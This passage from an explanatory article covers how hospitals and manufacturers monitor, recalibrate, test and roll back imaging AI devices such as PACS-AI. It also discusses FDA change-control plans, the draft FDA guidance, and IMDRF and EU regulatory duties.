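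An ordinary administrative problem caused the biggest loss. The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second trust's data, so they could not analyse that trust's images or outputs. An investigator looking into an injury months after an operation would face the same problem.

### From an alarm to a new version

PACS-AI, an open-source platform for running imaging AI inside hospitals, shows how part of the response to an alarm can work in practice. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at six Canadian institutions, four of which mainly analyse old images. The most detailed results come from the Montreal Heart Institute, where the AI estimates heart function and artery narrowing from X-ray video but does not guide instruments.

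To investigate drift, the team first needs to find out whether the images, the software or the patients have changed. Rerunning a fixed set of old scans helps narrow this down. If the masks differ from before, the software or computer has changed; if not, the new images are a more likely cause. Kadoury and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. They now ship each model with ten test examinations, and each hospital must reproduce the expected results before using the model.

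Good records make this step much faster. PACS-AI logs the input, output, time and model version for every result, and gives a reason whenever a model doesn't run. Over about six weeks in Montreal, 92 of 607 jobs failed, all because the study contained no images of the type the model needed. The software rejected these jobs before running the model, which is much safer than producing a result from the wrong images.

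Doctors' ratings also help with monitoring. Over 13 weeks, doctors in Montreal rated 638 results, 14.9% of those returned, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Among the 140 negative ratings, 41 cited a missed finding and 19 cited the wrong series of images or the wrong side of the body. Doctors were more likely to review results that the system had flagged or that seemed wrong, so the share of positive ratings is not an accuracy rate. For segmentation, PACS-AI also records how users edit an outline, which gives engineers more information than a rejection would.

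**Restricting use.** While the team investigates, the hospital can turn off the AI's masks for the affected scanner, structure or type of operation and leave the plain images available. The hospital should not have to wait for 391 checked cases before doing this. If three masks in a week leave out the same artery, the surgeon has good reason to stop using that type of mask immediately.

Recalibration changes a threshold or rescales the model's outputs. It needs fewer cases than retraining and suits a model that still ranks voxels correctly, as in the mammography study by Roschewitz and colleagues. If a new scanner hides detail or the training data lacked a type of implant, the manufacturer will probably have to retrain the model. Surgeons' edited masks can be used as training data, but only after an expert checks them for errors the surgeons missed.

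**Testing silently.** In silent mode, the new version processes current patients' scans without showing its results to the surgeon. Both versions can run on the same scans, so experts can compare them by checking only the scans where they differ. If they differ on 30 of 400 scans, experts check 30 instead of 400, but this doesn't reveal errors that both versions make.

The results should cover small groups of patients as well as the average. One PACS-AI model, which assesses the right side of the heart, had an AUROC of 0.80 in internal tests. In patients having a major heart attack caused by a blocked right coronary artery, its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing.

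Releasing the updated model to a few hospitals first limits the harm if it fails. Those hospitals should have different scanners and patients, because a trial at similar hospitals could miss faults that appear only with other equipment or populations. Each mask should be labelled with the model version that produced it, or the monitoring data will mix old and new results.

If an update makes performance worse, the manufacturer can roll back to the earlier version. Under PACS-AI's rules, a model whose performance or fairness falls outside its limits is tested silently again, then rolled back if the problem remains. Because a secure device rejects old software versions, the manufacturer has to put the old weights in a newly signed release with a higher version number. Rolling back won't help if the original problem was a new scanner, because the old model was already failing on that scanner's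 images.

### Changes that FDA authorises in advance

A manufacturer that had to seek a new clearance for every retrained model might put off useful updates. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets it make specified changes without a new submission. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*.

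For example, a plan for a spine device might allow the manufacturer to add training scans from new CBCT scanners. The plan could require a Dice score of at least 0.90 on a separate test set, no more labelling errors than before, and no loss of accuracy on the old scanners. If the new model met every condition, the manufacturer could release it. Using the device to outline tumours would be a different purpose and would normally need a new submission.

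How well a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) works depends on its tests. If the manufacturer reuses the same test set for every update, it may gradually select models that happen to do well on those scans. Fresh test cases for each update would reduce this risk.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, notes that PCCPs could also cover local versions of a model. In its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), "customization" means choosing settings from a range the manufacturer has already tested, while "localization" can mean retraining the model on a hospital's own data. Retraining might suit a hospital with an unusual patient population, but it would make pooling harder, because a fault in one hospital's model is weak evidence about the models at other hospitals.

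### FDA's draft guidance and its 2027 priorities

FDA's most detailed advice on monitoring AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was released on 7 January and is still a draft. It suggests that a monitoring plan look for changes in patients, images and users' behaviour, as well as corrupted inputs such as missing values and duplicate records. It also suggests that the plan explain how the manufacturer will release corrections and tell users what the monitoring has found.

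The guidance would not be binding even in final form. According to the draft, FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, the route the Accuro 3S took, unless the rules for that type of device call for one. For a De Novo device, FDA can require monitoring for the whole class, and for the highest-risk devices it can make monitoring a condition of approval. Manufacturers must still maintain a quality system and file adverse-event reports, whichever route they use.

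Two industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, objected that the draft took a one-size-fits-all approach and did not address simpler AI systems, the regulatory affairs society RAPS reported. They are partly right, because software that only adjusts image brightness needs less monitoring, and so less paperwork, than software that outlines an artery. The plan should therefore match the risk, and navigation software would still need a thorough one.

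For fiscal 2026, FDA planned to finalise the guidance only if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive. On 1 October 2026, it moved the guidance to its top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). FDA is accepting comments on its priorities until 30 November. The list sets a goal for the coming 12 months, not a deadline, and the guidance also missed the previous year's goals.

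### International and European rules

The IMDRF document, dated 7 April 2026, is also a draft and creates no legal duties. It is most useful for describing how manufacturers and hospitals depend on each other. The manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring a device, but hospitals hold much of the data. IMDRF therefore recommends that manufacturers work out which tasks to share and explain them to users. IMDRF also suggests deciding in advance what will trigger an investigation, and looking into frequent overrides by doctors even when technical scores seem normal.

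The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, legally requires manufacturers to collect and review data about a device throughout its life. They must report serious incidents, as well as any statistically significant rise in less serious ones if the rise could substantially affect the balance of benefits and risks. A manufacturer would need statistics like those described above to recognise such a rise.

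The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Manufacturers will have to build in automatic logging and follow a monitoring plan. Hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee the AI, monitor its performance, tell the manufacturer about risks, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The 30-day limit in the FAMOS simulation would be too short for such logs.

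According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

### What falls to manufacturers and to hospitals

| Task | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Supply test scans, expected results and known limits | Test the device on its own scanners and patients |
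| Routine monitoring | Combine results from all sites and look for shared faults | Record corrections and have experts check a random sample |
| Changes to equipment | State which scanners and settings the device supports | Report a new scanner or protocol before using it with the AI |
| After an alarm | Find the cause and warn other hospitals | Restrict use and save the scans, masks and logs |
| Updates | Retrain, test, document and release the new version | Check the new version locally before surgeons rely on it |

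*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement from five radiology societies, advises hospitals to test an AI model on the patients it will serve before introducing it, then watch for changes in its accuracy. It also warns that if care falls below the accepted standard, the developer and the hospital may be liable as well as the doctor.

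A small hospital is unlikely to have a statistician, or a surgeon with time to check masks each week. It can still keep the records, rerun the test scans after every software update, and report scanner changes. The purchase contract is a good place to settle who pays for the expert checks, how long each side keeps the data, and how quickly the manufacturer must respond to an alarm.
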